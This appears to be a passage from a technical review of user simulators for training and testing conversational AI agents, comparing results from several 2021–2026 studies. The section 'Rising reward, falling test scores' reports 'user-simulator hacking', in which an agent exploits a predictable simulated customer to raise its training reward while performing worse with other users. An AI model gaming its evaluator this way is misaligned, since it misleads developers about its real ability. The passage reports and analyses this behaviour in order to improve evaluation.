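Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021), in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, made several simulators by training small neural networks to imitate a single agenda-based simulator for tasks such as booking hotels and trains. Each network started from different random settings, so each made somewhat different choices. Tang and colleagues call the set DUME, for Diverse User Model Ensemble.

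The table shows the success rates of systems trained with three reinforcement-learning methods. In the last column, the original simulator simulated the user most of the time, and a copy occasionally replaced it for up to five steps.

| Training method | Original simulator only | Unrestricted use of copies | Short, occasional use of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| DQN | 74.4% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
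| GDPL | 86.5% | 72.8% | 93.2% |

Unrestricted use of the copies made every system worse. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the copies' mistakes, which accumulate over a conversation. Short interventions gave the system some variety while keeping the conversation fairly sensible. Success peaked with five copies and declined with seven or nine.

All these tests used the original simulator, so they don't show whether the systems would do better with unfamiliar users. The copies also learned only from the original, so they inherited its errors about people. In the terms used earlier for pooling, random starts add simulator-specific error but leave the shared error unchanged.

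Liu and colleagues (2023), in *One cannot stand for everyone!*, trained one system with several simulators, choosing which to use next based on the system's progress. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Their method favours simulators with which the system still does badly, but keeps returning to the others so that the system doesn't lose its ability to deal with them. On a restaurant-search task, the resulting system did better than systems trained with any single simulator. It also did better with simulators not used in training. The study included human evaluations as well as tests with simulators.

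Another approach combines several models inside one simulator. In *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants*, Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães (2024) trained a separate model for each trait, such as being wordy or uncooperative. To simulate a user with several traits, they took a weighted average of the models' next-word probabilities. The specialised models reproduced extreme traits better than one model trained on all of them. For wordy users, the distance between the simulated and reference message lengths was 0.12 with the specialised model and 2.10 with the joint one. A single trained simulator can therefore fail to reproduce unusual users even when its training data include them. However, a blended simulator produces only one conversation, so a developer can't see where its component models disagree.

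### Rising reward, falling test scores

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent exploits the predictable habits of the model playing the user. They trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. For one version, the customer's sampling temperature was 0.1, which makes its replies nearly predictable. For the other, it was 1.0, which varies them more.

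The agent trained with the predictable, low-temperature customer earned a higher training reward and reached it sooner. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on τ²-Bench at intervals during training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test customer, the agent trained at low temperature kept its high scores. With GPT-4.1 as the test customer, that agent's retail score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while the agent trained at high temperature held steady or improved and eventually overtook it.

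A developer who tested only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have kept training long after the agent started to get worse with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent got worse with people.

The reward came from comparing the database with the correct final state, so the agent couldn't have raised it by impressing a judge. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The scores are also consistent with the agent having had too little practice with other ways of talking. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the conversations to see whether the agent was getting hints.

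Raising the temperature is an easy but partial remedy, because it varies the simulated customer's wording more than the rest of its behavior. Zeng and colleagues propose training with simulators built on different models but leave this to future work.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison with other companies' models. The final 32-billion-parameter agent, trained at the higher temperature, scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, close to the 80.0% listed for GPT-5. However, the agent was tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulator used in its training, while GPT-5 was tested with GPT-4.1. The improvement over the original Qwen model is better supported, because that model scored 40.7% with the same DeepSeek simulator, though some of the 38.8-point gain may still come from adaptation to DeepSeek.

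### Assistants that differ only in their training simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained four copies of a small Qwen assistant. The copies had the same starting model, judges and training method, and only the simulated user differed. All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-play simulator received a prompt with the user's aim.
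- The real-opening simulator began with a real person's first message, and the model wrote the rest.
- The persona simulator also received a description such as "be impatient".
- The fine-tuned simulator was trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models.

Suh and colleagues then tested every assistant with every simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator that none of the assistants had trained with. It was trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. Two language models judged the conversations, and the table gives their average scores out of 100.

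| Simulator in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
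| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. With the basic role-play simulator as the test user, the four trained assistants score within 1.1 points of each other, so a developer would have little reason to prefer one. With the fine-tuned simulator, their scores span 9.6 points.

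The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores highest in every row. The last row is not a fully independent test, because both fine-tuned simulators learned from WildChat users. The assistant's small leads in the role-play rows are more informative, because it does at least as well there as the assistants trained with the role-play simulators.

The difference also depends on the length of the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with real openings, turn by turn. The gap between them widened as the conversation went on when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed roughly constant with the real-opening simulator. A test that stops after one or two turns could miss much of the difference, even with a suitable simulator.

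Assistants trained with a role-playing persona simulator did not clearly improve when the simulator used a stronger model. Suh and colleagues tested them on WildBench, where the assistant writes the next reply in 1,024 real conversations and other language models check it against a list of requirements. Replacing the persona simulator's model with the newer and larger Qwen3-32B raised the share of requirements met from 57.7% to 59.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among fine-tuned simulators, moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 60.7% to 64.8%.

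### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues also recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Participants took at least five turns, each time choosing the better reply and continuing from it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with basic role-play. The assistant trained with basic role-play won only 50.6% against the untrained one (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%).

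People therefore saw little or no benefit from training with basic role-play, but all five simulators in the table showed a large one. With every simulator, including the two fine-tuned ones, the trained assistant scored at least 11.9 points higher than the untrained one. A developer who pooled the five would have seen no disagreement about whether the training helped.

Averaging the rows gives 63.4 for the untrained assistant, 79.4 after basic role-play, 81.9 after real openings, 83.0 after personas and 85.3 after the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench ranks the five assistants in the same order. But the pool overstates the gain from training with basic role-play, which is 73% of the gain from the fine-tuned simulator in the pool and only 24% on WildBench.

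The judges may explain much of this discrepancy. The two models that scored the results in the table also supplied the training reward, so all the trained assistants were optimised for those judges' preferences. This introduces a shared error into the table. Suh and colleagues recognise this problem and used different judges for WildBench. A final test needs new judges as well as new simulated users.

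The human study covered only writing, where training with the fine-tuned simulator seems to help most. On WildBench, its advantage over training with basic role-play was 12.9 points for creative writing, but there was no clear difference for mathematics or coding. People using the assistants for those tasks might have had no preference.

### Nine unfamiliar users

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested trained agents with a wider range of simulators. They built their own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, by training it on human conversations, people's reports of what they were thinking, and 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as changing requirements midway. From the same Qwen model, they trained both an agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and an agent with MIMESIS-9B. A third agent trained with MIMESIS-9B and also received coaching notes. A language model wrote these after each conversation,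 using the simulator's private reasoning and next message to explain how the agent could have replied better.

None of the nine user simulators used for testing were used in training. The first five are general-purpose models, and the other four are models trained to simulate users. The agents attempted eight kinds of task, and the table shows the average across all eight and the results for τ-bench alone.

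| Test user | All tasks, GPT-5.5 | All tasks, MIMESIS | All tasks, MIMESIS and coaching | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, MIMESIS | τ-bench, MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 12.7 | 19.4 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 15.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 25.5 | 18.8 |
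| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 12.7 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | 30.7 | 32.5 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Mean | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |

The three agents rank in the same order by overall average with all nine users. Because the tasks use different scales, Phan and colleagues also ranked the agents within each kind of task and averaged the ranks. The order is the same with eight of the nine users, but with Gemini the agent without coaching comes out slightly ahead.

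The nine rows are repeated measurements of the same three agents. They are good evidence that these agents differ, but weaker evidence that training with MIMESIS would produce a better agent every time. Checking that would require training several agents with each method.

On τ-bench, the ranking of the three agents depends on which simulated user plays the customer, and each agent comes first with at least two of the nine. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because one run with a success rate near 15% on 165 tasks has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. Pooled over the nine simulated users, the coached agent succeeds on 14.3% of tasks and the GPT-5.5-trained agent on 14.1%, so the clear overall winner has no visible advantage in customer service.

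The simulators disagree more on the persuasion tasks. With HumanLM-8B as the user, the coached agent scored 65.9, up from 46.0 before reinforcement learning. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the user, it scored 28.2, down from 54.8. Training appears to have made the agent much more persuasive or much less so, depending on the simulated listener. Averaging the two results would hide the most useful finding, that neither represents listeners in general.

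Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion tasks, so every agent scored zero. A developer needs to check for such conversations and should leave them out of a pool's average, because a refusal by the simulator can look like a failure by the agent.

Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people, but they compared simulators with human results on τ-bench. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time with three general-purpose models as customers. The success rate they list with people is 63.6%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same rate with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent, and the other human reference figures match theirs too. If Phan and colleagues reused those conversations, part of the gap may come from the newer agent. A simulator that brought GPT-5.5 down to 63.6% would then be too difficult.

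MIMESIS-9B predicted people's preferences between agents badly in the comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues. It may still be better than GPT-5.5 for training agents, since an agent can learn from demanding simulated users even if their reactions are a poor guide to which agent is best.

### Keeping a simulator for the final test

A developer should keep at least one simulator out of development and use it for the final test, even if the agent is not trained with reinforcement learning. Repeatedly rewriting an agent's instructions after reading its failed conversations with a simulator also adapts the agent to that simulator, though more slowly.

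The simulator reserved for the final test needs to differ substantially from the one used in development. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with a basic role-play simulator, and it gained 20.0 points over the untrained assistant when tested with that same simulator. The gain was 19.6 points with the real-opening simulator, 16.7 with the persona simulator and 12.0 with the fine-tuned one. If the final test had used only the real-opening simulator, almost all the improvement would have seemed to carry over. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained between 20.2 and 24.2 points across all five simulators.

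The gain over the old version of the system is more useful than the raw score, because a low score with the held-out simulator may only mean that it plays a more difficult user. Testing the old version with the same simulator shows whether this is the case.

The reserved simulator also loses its independence if the developer uses it to make choices. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a developer could sensibly have used GPT-4.1 to decide when to stop training. The final test would then have needed a third simulator, because the developer would have picked the version that happened to do best with GPT-4.1.

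An assistant that does well with several reserved simulators may still not benefit people, as the basic role-play assistant shows. Testing the old and new versions with people checks this directly, but detecting a small improvement requires a fairly large study. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 participants and 450 choices for each pair of assistants, and their margin of error was still about four percentage points.
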